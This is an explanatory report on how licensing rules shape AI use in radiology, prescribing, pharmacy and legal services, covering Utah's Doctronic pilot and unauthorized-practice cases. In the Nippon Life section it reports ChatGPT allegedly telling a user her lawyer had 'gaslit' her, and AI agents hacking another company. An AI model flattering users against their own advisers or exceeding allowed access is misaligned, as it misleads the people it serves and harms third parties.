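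In a 2023 experiment, Nikhil Agarwal and co-authors varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history. The history made diagnoses more accurate, but on average the AI's predictions did not, because radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had already seen themselves. Agarwal and co-authors concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case either to the AI or to a human, and seldom to both. In a 2004 mammography trial, specialists who saw computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while those without prompts found 68 percent. The first group apparently relied on the prompts too much, taking a missing prompt as a sign that the film showed no cancer.

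The software in both experiments is now old, and the radiologists in the pulmonary embolism study came to agree with their tool more often. But a rule that a human must approve every AI reading imposes the arrangement that Agarwal and co-authors found least useful. Hospital managers have begun to challenge such rules. In 2026 the head of New York City's public hospitals proposed letting AI read some images alone, but a state rule requires a human reader. Here the law is clearly blocking a change that a large employer wants to make, which is hard to establish where nobody has tried to make one.

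### Prescribing in Utah

Utah has gone further than any other state in lifting the licensing barrier. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, runs a regulatory sandbox that waives specific laws for supervised trials. Since January 2026 the health-technology company Doctronic has used the sandbox to renew prescriptions with AI. A chatbot asks patients about their medication and history, checks a national pharmacy database, and then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a physician. The fee is $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note on the pilot by the law firm Dinsmore.

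The waiver lets Doctronic's system extend an existing prescription for a chronic condition by 30, 60 or 90 days, but not start a drug, alter a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. According to the AI office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office cannot grant a waiver without the agency that regulates the profession. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), to which the state's licensing division is also a party, patients keep every right to sue, and either the office or the company may end the trial at any time. The agreement runs for 12 months from signing. Open Minds' trade summary, *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, dates the signing to October 2025, so the agreement would end in October 2026 unless the state extended it.

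News reports have often described the renewals as happening without a doctor, as Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, did in July. Utah's own documents show otherwise for at least the first few months. In a letter of 21 April, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office set out three phases:

- In Phase One, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
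- In Phase Two, a clinician reviews renewals soon after the AI has issued them.
- In Phase Three, the AI renews prescriptions on its own and clinicians check a random sample.

The pilot was then still in Phase One. Sources differ on what it takes to leave that phase. Dinsmore puts the threshold at 250 reviewed renewals in each drug class, whereas Drug Topics (2026) mentions only the first 250 requests.

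Moving from Phase One to Phase Two takes away physicians' power to stop a renewal before the patient gets the drug, but hardly reduces their work if they still review every case. Moving to Phase Three removes most of that work, because physicians review only a sample. Dinsmore puts the sample at about 10 percent, so renewals would take about a tenth as much physician time. Doctronic has a strong financial reason to reach Phase Three. At a primary care salary of $265,000 for a 2,000-hour year, its $4 price covers less than two minutes of a physician's time, before any other costs.

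The safety record is good so far, but limited. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious incidents, according to the AI office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where the AI and the physician disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk to the patient as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible vulnerabilities, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. In May, Medical Economics (2026) said the initial results suggested that the programme was working.

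The status page didn't give the number of renewals, which makes "no serious incidents" hard to interpret. With 250 renewals, for example, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing no serious incidents even if the true rate were 1.2 percent. A physician also approved every renewal, so the record reflects the AI and the physician together. How often they disagreed, and who was right, would be a better guide to Phase Three. Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99 percent of the time, as Deseret News (2026) reported, but that is the company's own figure, and writing a treatment plan is a different task from renewing a prescription.

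Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter on 20 April that called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the state made it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that patients who keep refilling a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day, mainly on the grounds that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so care already met the usual standard. The pilot is meant to phase out this human approval, so that defence will not work in Phase Three.

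The board could not stop the pilot because in Utah it only advises the licensing division. This weakens the argument that professionals who control licensing boards will keep AI out. Utah's physicians could only write a letter because they lacked the power North Carolina's dentists had to order competitors to stop. The state did offer them a role in reviewing the data and vetting later proposals. In May the AI office examined one of the main clinical concerns, whether the AI should need access to a patient's existing health record. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the pilot with the information clinicians routinely have when they renew a prescription, which is a fairer comparison than an ideal appointment.

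Utah has since used the sandbox for other prescriptions. An agreement on psychiatric drugs excludes antipsychotics, lithium and any medicine that needs new laboratory tests, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. The AI must pass a case to a human if it detects signs of self-harm, mania or pregnancy. These rules limit the AI to the simplest renewals, which probably take up little of a psychiatrist's day.

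### Licensing the software

Sandbox waivers expire, so companies need a change in the law to keep treating patients. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model bill that would license AI companies as health care providers. In its most permissive category, software could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a human supervising each case. The January 2026 version, *The AI Medical Services Act*, presents this as the path nurse practitioners followed.

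The bill would also take control away from the existing professions. It would create an 11-member board with one seat for a physician, and the governor could dismiss members at will. Any rule restricting what AI may do would need a two-thirds vote. Private insurers would have to recognise the new kind of provider, which would remove one of the payment barriers that radiology software faces. Medicare would not have to, since a state cannot bind a federal programme.

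A revised version followed in September. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a two-year provisional licence for new companies, followed by a full one if the company's AI did at least as well as a reasonably prudent human. If the state did not decide within 90 days, the company would automatically get the provisional licence on its sworn statement. Azra Bihorac, the physician who writes the blog, objects that the bill is presented as ending protection for one set of economic interests, while its cap on damages protects another. She also points out that the company's medical director, the only physician involved, would not automatically be liable for what the AI did. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, and both failed.

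Contributors to JAMA journals have suggested a slower route, licensing clinical AI in stages, much as a trainee doctor works under supervision before practising alone. Utah's three phases already resemble this. The main difference from Cicero's bill is that a staged licence would require the company to show that its system is safe before the system is given more freedom, whereas the bill would presume that an AI service is lawful unless the state identifies a specific risk.

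The AMA has become more open to AI doing clinical work but firmer that AI cannot hold the title of physician. In March a proposed resolution, *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), called for model laws against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. In June the AMA adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool under physicians' oversight. Its October framework, as Nonalgorithmic reports, accepts that an AI system could gain authority over a defined clinical function if the evidence supports it. A footnote adds that this would not be a licence to practise medicine. A liability brief later that month assigned responsibility according to who could have prevented the harm, so developers would be responsible for design and physicians only for judgements they could meaningfully make. In November the AMA published an article entitled *Who can be licensed as a physician?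 Not AI*.

These positions are consistent if the AMA mainly wants to protect the physician's legal role. A state could follow the AMA's October framework and authorise an AI system to renew blood-pressure prescriptions without calling it a doctor. Physicians would keep their exclusive licence but lose the hours of work they now spend on renewals. The AMA has much more reason to fight the Cicero bill, which would create a competitor that could bill insurers and take on patients.

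Some states are instead tightening their rules on AI. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI from providing therapy, but let licensed therapists use it for administrative and similar support. A Texas law, SB 815, lets the state's insurance department audit the algorithms that health plans use to review claims, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. A national company's product may therefore be a licensed provider in one state and illegal in another. This would slow the company down, though a few large permissive states might be enough to pay for the product's development.

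### Pharmacists

Pharmacists still check AI-approved renewals. Utah requires Doctronic to label its renewals so pharmacists can recognise them, and pharmacists can request a physician's review if they have doubts. The pilot may not save pharmacies much work. A pharmacy specialist quoted in Drug Topics expects that many patients will learn they are out of refills only when the pharmacy tells them, and that staff will keep contacting the patient's usual doctor.

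State laws generally require a pharmacist to check a prescription before the patient receives the drug. Technicians may count, label and package drugs, and some states let them make the final check that the right product is in the bottle. Many states limit how many technicians one pharmacist may supervise. Remote dispensing, in which a technician hands over drugs while a pharmacist supervises by video, is legal in many states, but often only if the site is a minimum distance from the nearest ordinary pharmacy.

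Unlike a crew rule, a limit on technicians per pharmacist protects pharmacists' jobs only as long as pharmacies need technicians. Under a limit of four, a pharmacy with eight technicians must employ two pharmacists. If a dispensing machine replaces four of the technicians, the limit requires only one pharmacist. Only the requirement that a pharmacist check each prescription then protects the second pharmacist's job.

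Dispensing machines have not visibly reduced the number of pharmacists so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 210,000 pharmacists in 2000 and 330,000 in 2023, and hospitals and large pharmacies installed many of the machines between those years. These totals are not enough to isolate the machines' effect, because an ageing population and Medicare's drug benefit, which began in 2006, increased the number of prescriptions over the same period.

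Pharmacists' pay, by contrast, fell by roughly 15 percent after inflation between 2010 and 2024, although the median rose from about $112,000 to $137,000 in cash terms. The growing supply of pharmacists is a more likely cause than automation, since new pharmacy schools had opened across the country and the annual number of graduates had roughly doubled since 2000. Pharmacists needed a licence throughout, but this requirement could not keep wages from falling once so many more people were able to get one.

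## Lawyers and the rules against unauthorized practice

Lawyers mostly produce text, which language models write well, so licensing may matter more in law than in jobs that also require manual work or equipment. Every American state restricts the unauthorized practice of law, and software companies have faced challenges under these rules since the 1990s. Courts have sometimes ruled against the companies, but settlements and changes in the law have generally let them keep operating.

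### What counts as practising law

States define legal practice broadly, and in different ways. In New York it includes giving legal advice to particular clients, according to *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. In the 1990s, Texas's definition included any service that required legal skill or knowledge, such as preparing a will. Missouri restricts who may draft, or help draft, documents that affect legal rights.

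Enforcement varies too. New York's attorney general can sue anyone who practises law without a licence, and a court can hold the offender in civil or criminal contempt. In Texas, a committee of six lawyers and three lay members enforced the rules, according to Quimbee's summary of *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*. Customers sometimes sue as well.

In a March 2026 decision, the federal judge Lewis Kaplan of New York wrote that anyone may publish a guide to when a defendant should raise each defence (reprinted at length on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy in *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law*, 2026). But with narrow exceptions, he wrote, only a lawyer may tell a specific person which defence to raise in their own case. A chatbot is hard to classify under this rule because its developer releases one product to everybody, as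 the publisher of a guide does, but each user gets an answer about their own situation.

### People and companies in court

A federal statute dating from 1789 lets people represent themselves in federal court, and states have similar rules. People who do so may draft their filings with AI, although some judges require them to disclose it. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, cites two studies that flagged AI writing in more than 18 percent of filings by people without lawyers. The share has risen every year since ChatGPT came out. Detection software makes mistakes, so the trend is more informative than the exact figure. We also don't know how many of these people would otherwise have hired a lawyer. Many could not have afforded one, so their use of AI replaced no paid work.

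In *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), the Supreme Court restated the old rule that a corporation may appear in federal court only through licensed counsel. A corporation cannot speak for itself, so whoever appears for it is representing someone else. Most states have a similar rule, often with an exception for small claims. The rule guarantees lawyers a part in companies' lawsuits, but it doesn't cover legal work outside court, where a company may use software to research the law or draft its own contracts.

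### Software companies and the ban

Quicken Family Lawyer, a program from Parsons Technology, offered forms for wills and agreements, with instructions. In January 1999 a federal judge in Texas ruled that selling it was the practice of law, and then banned it from the state. The Texas legislature then exempted software that carries a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. The Fifth Circuit lifted the ban on 29 June in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc* (1999). Read literally, the Texas exemption also covers a chatbot with the right notice, though legislators in 1999 were presumably thinking of programs that filled in forms.

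Customers of LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, answered a branching questionnaire, software put their answers into a template, and employees checked the result for errors such as misspellings. Missouri customers sued, and in 2011 a federal judge refused to rule for the company before trial. The judge saw little difference between this service and a lawyer who questions a client and then writes the document. Using a computer "does not change the essence of this transaction", according to *Missouri Federal Court Says LegalZoom Could be Engaged in the Unauthorized Practice* (2011), on Eric Goldman's blog.

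Truth on the Market's *Gillian Hadfield on Evidence-based Regulation for Law* (2011) points out that the judge relied partly on the role of the unlicensed people who programmed the software and reviewed the documents. Usually no one reviews a chatbot's answers, but people still built the system. LegalZoom settled just before the trial, making $6 million in benefits available to customers. It could stay in Missouri if it changed some of its practices, according to the ABA Journal's *LegalZoom Can Continue to Offer Documents in Missouri Under Proposed Settlement*.

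LegalZoom and the North Carolina State Bar, which regulates lawyers, settled in October 2015. They agreed that offering LegalZoom's interactive software did not count as practising law as long as the company met certain conditions for up to two years (North Carolina Superior Court, *LegalZoom.com, Inc. v. North Carolina State Bar*, 2015). A North Carolina lawyer had to review every blank template, and LegalZoom could not disclaim liability to its customers. LegalZoom (2015) said this required no material change to its business. A 2016 state law made the exemption permanent for document websites that register every year and meet seven consumer protections (Bloomberg Law, *N.C. Law Regulates LegalZoom, Other Legal Doc Providers*).

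The template rule kept a lawyer involved but reserved very little work for lawyers. If a lawyer spends ten hours reviewing a will template and 5,000 people then buy wills made from it, the review takes about seven seconds of the lawyer's time per customer, and less with each further sale.

The case against DoNotPay, which advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer", concerned advertising rather than licensing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, alleged that the company never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The final order (FTC, 2025) requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and bars it from comparing its service with a real lawyer's without evidence.

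### Free-speech challenges

If legal advice is speech, the constitutional right to free speech might limit the ban. Upsolve, a New York nonprofit, has tested this argument on behalf of human volunteers. Debt-collection cases make up about a quarter of all lawsuits in the state's courts, and in 70 to 90 percent of them the defendant never responds and loses by default. New York provides a one-page form where defendants tick their defences, but some of the options use legal terms such as "laches" and "mitigate damages". Upsolve wanted to train non-lawyers, including a pastor in the South Bronx, to help defendants fill it out for free.

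In 2022 a judge stopped New York from enforcing the ban against the volunteers, but the Second Circuit overturned that order in September 2025. The appeals court agreed that the ban restricted their speech, but held that the restriction did not depend on what they said, so the state had to pass only a moderately demanding test. Judge Kaplan applied this test in March 2026 and dismissed the case. He accepted that New York could require something short of a full law licence, such as targeted training, but held that the Constitution left the choice to the state.

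On 30 March the Supreme Court declined to review the 2025 ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026). Upsolve has also appealed Kaplan's decision. On 31 March the Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar* and applied its strictest test to Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors when the therapy consists only of talk. It did so because Colorado restricted one viewpoint, according to NAAG's *Supreme Court Report, Volume 33, Issue 10* (2026). New York's ban covers all legal advice, so *Chiles* may not help Upsolve much.

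A North Carolina case tested whether licensing rules may cover maps and data. Michael Jones, who ran a one-man drone business, wanted to sell aerial maps from which customers could measure distances. The state's surveying board told him this was unlicensed surveying. Someone with only a high-school education needs at least seven years of experience under a surveyor to get the licence. According to the Institute for Justice, the libertarian law firm that represented him, Jones had said a drone could collect in ten minutes what might take a crew several hours.

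In *360 Virtual Drone Services LLC v. Ritter*, Wynn (2024) upheld the restriction for a unanimous federal appeals court. The judge treated selling such maps as professional conduct that only incidentally involves speech, because customers rely on the measurements and errors can also affect their neighbours. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026. Rinehart cites the trial court's ruling as evidence that courts have been unfriendly to automation in licensed work, and the appeals court's decision strengthens his point. But the decision doesn't stop a licensed surveyor from using the same drone with a much smaller crew. State law already lets unlicensed assistants work under a surveyor's supervision.

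### Protecting clients or protecting lawyers

For part of the nineteenth century, some states let almost anyone practise law. New Hampshire extended the right to every citizen over 21 in 1842, and Indiana to every voter in 1851. Berry and Greenberg (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae Cato Institute in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants and Reversal*, argue that lawyers later campaigned for bans on unauthorized practice to keep out competitors. They quote the Stanford law professor Deborah Rhode, who found a consensus among historians that the public had not asked for the campaign. The American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation, set up its first committee on unauthorized practice in 1930.

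Berry and Greenberg wrote in support of Upsolve, and their history leaves out evidence that doesn't fit their account. In 1841, long before that campaign, the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief because an unlicensed agent had signed it. Kalish reports that the court said the licensing law protected litigants from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Professional self-interest also does not explain who supported New York in the Upsolve case. Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law* lists legal-aid organisations, consumer-law experts and civil-rights groups on the state's side, though the NAACP and libertarian groups backed Upsolve. Legal-aid organisations had few fees to protect because they serve people who cannot pay.

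Clients need some protection because they often cannot tell bad legal advice from good until they have missed a deadline or given up a right, but this doesn't establish that the adviser must be a lawyer. North Carolina's settlement made LegalZoom responsible for its mistakes, and the FTC punished DoNotPay for making claims it had never tested. These remedies prevent bad advice less directly than an examination does, but they can apply to a company whose product could never take one.

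### ChatGPT and the insurer

The most important pending case on AI and unauthorized practice is Nippon Life Insurance Company of America's 2026 suit against OpenAI. In its complaint, Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with a contract and abusing the legal process. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with the insurer in January 2024. When she asked about reopening it a year later, her lawyer told her she could not. Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT then agreed with her that the lawyer had "gaslit" her, and that she fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write 21 motions, a subpoena and eight other documents. According to the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, she then began a new lawsuit with ChatGPT's help.

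Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself, so the licensing question is whether OpenAI was entitled to help her. In Kalish's view, an unlicensed friend who gave her the same advice would clearly have broken Illinois law. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law. OpenAI also argues that a program that predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent that the other two claims require. Nippon Life replies that it is suing OpenAI, which is responsible for its product. It has also pointed out that OpenAI itself described AI agents that hacked another company as "hyperfocused" on their goal.

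Nippon Life's lawsuit against OpenAI is an awkward test of licensing law. Nippon Life relies on an Illinois statute from the 1800s meant for unlicensed individuals. It did not invoke a 1917 law that bans corporations from providing legal services, which seems to fit OpenAI better. The court might therefore reject the claim without settling whether an AI company may give legal advice in Illinois. Nippon Life is also the opponent of the person who got the advice, rather than a client whom the advice harmed. The case was still undecided in October 2026.

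Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt, said in Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025) that it is hard to know whom to sue when a chatbot writes a contract. She expects states to stop treating much of this work as the practice of law. Small companies are easier targets. Allensworth describes a Tennessee programmer who sold face-recognition software to schools and hospitals until the board for alarm installers demanded that he get a licence. He said that getting one would take months, which effectively shut down his business.

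### Changing the rules

When Nippon Life sued OpenAI, New York legislators were considering a bill to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and to let users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. A law that banned only posing would work like state certification rather than a licence, because a chatbot that told users it was not a lawyer could still draft their contracts.

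Most states bar businesses with non-lawyer owners from practising law, so an AI company with such owners cannot hire lawyers to approve its output there. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld North Carolina's ban against a challenge from a trade association that wanted its staff lawyers to advise members by phone. Doctronic faced no such obstacle in Utah when it had physicians approve its prescription renewals.

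In 2021, Arizona dropped its ban on non-lawyers owning law firms. It has since licensed more than 100 firms with non-lawyer owners, including one owned by the accounting company KPMG. Arizona and Colorado also let some paralegals provide limited legal services, as the Institute for Justice (2026) notes, much as states let nurse practitioners do part of a doctor's work.

Utah's Supreme Court opened a sandbox for legal services in 2020, separate from the state's later one for AI. It admits practitioners who are not lawyers and firms with non-lawyer owners. By January 2024 they had provided more than 76,000 services and drawn 14 complaints, according to the *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* by IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver. Nine of the complaints involved a defined harm to the customer, or about one for every 8,400 services. Three audits found no substantial harm. Complaints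 probably undercount the harm, since people who never learn that they had a good defence will not complain about losing it. The sandbox tested new owners and practitioners more than AI, so its results support Upsolve's case more than OpenAI's.

### Lawyers' hours

Inside a law firm, the ban on unauthorized practice directly protects very few hours of work. Lawyers may delegate most research and drafting if they supervise the work and take responsibility for it, and no rule sets how many people a partner must employ. The partner may sign a brief that five junior lawyers wrote, or one that software wrote and one junior lawyer checked. Someone must actually check the software's work. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting cases that ChatGPT had invented.

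The licence also doesn't protect what lawyers earn from each task. In a 2024 ethics opinion, the ABA said lawyers who charge by the hour may bill only for the time they spend, including time checking AI output. If AI cuts a ten-hour task to three hours at $400 an hour, the bill falls from $4,000 to $1,200. The firm then needs more than three times as many such tasks to earn the same amount, unless it switches to fixed fees.

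Thirty percent of lawyers in an ABA survey said they used AI in 2024, up from 11 percent a year earlier. Hiring held up at first, and about 93 percent of 2024 law graduates had jobs ten months after graduating, the highest rate on record according to NALP, an association that tracks legal hiring. But large firms often recruit students two years before they start work, so the hiring figures mostly reflect decisions firms made before today's models existed.

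Paralegals are a useful comparison because they do legal work, generally without a licence. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of lawyers will grow by about 4 percent between 2024 and 2034, while the number of paralegals will hardly change. This difference is consistent with the idea that a licence protects jobs, but it could also arise without licensing if paralegals' work is easier to automate. It is also only a forecast.

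AI can also create work for lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* warns businesses that they may have to defend themselves against more frivolous or defective lawsuits. Nippon Life, which is seeking $300,000 in compensation from OpenAI, needed a licensed lawyer to answer motions that a woman with a chatbot could file without a licence. If most of that sum is legal fees, at an illustrative $500 an hour, her motions created up to 600 hours of work for the insurer's lawyers.
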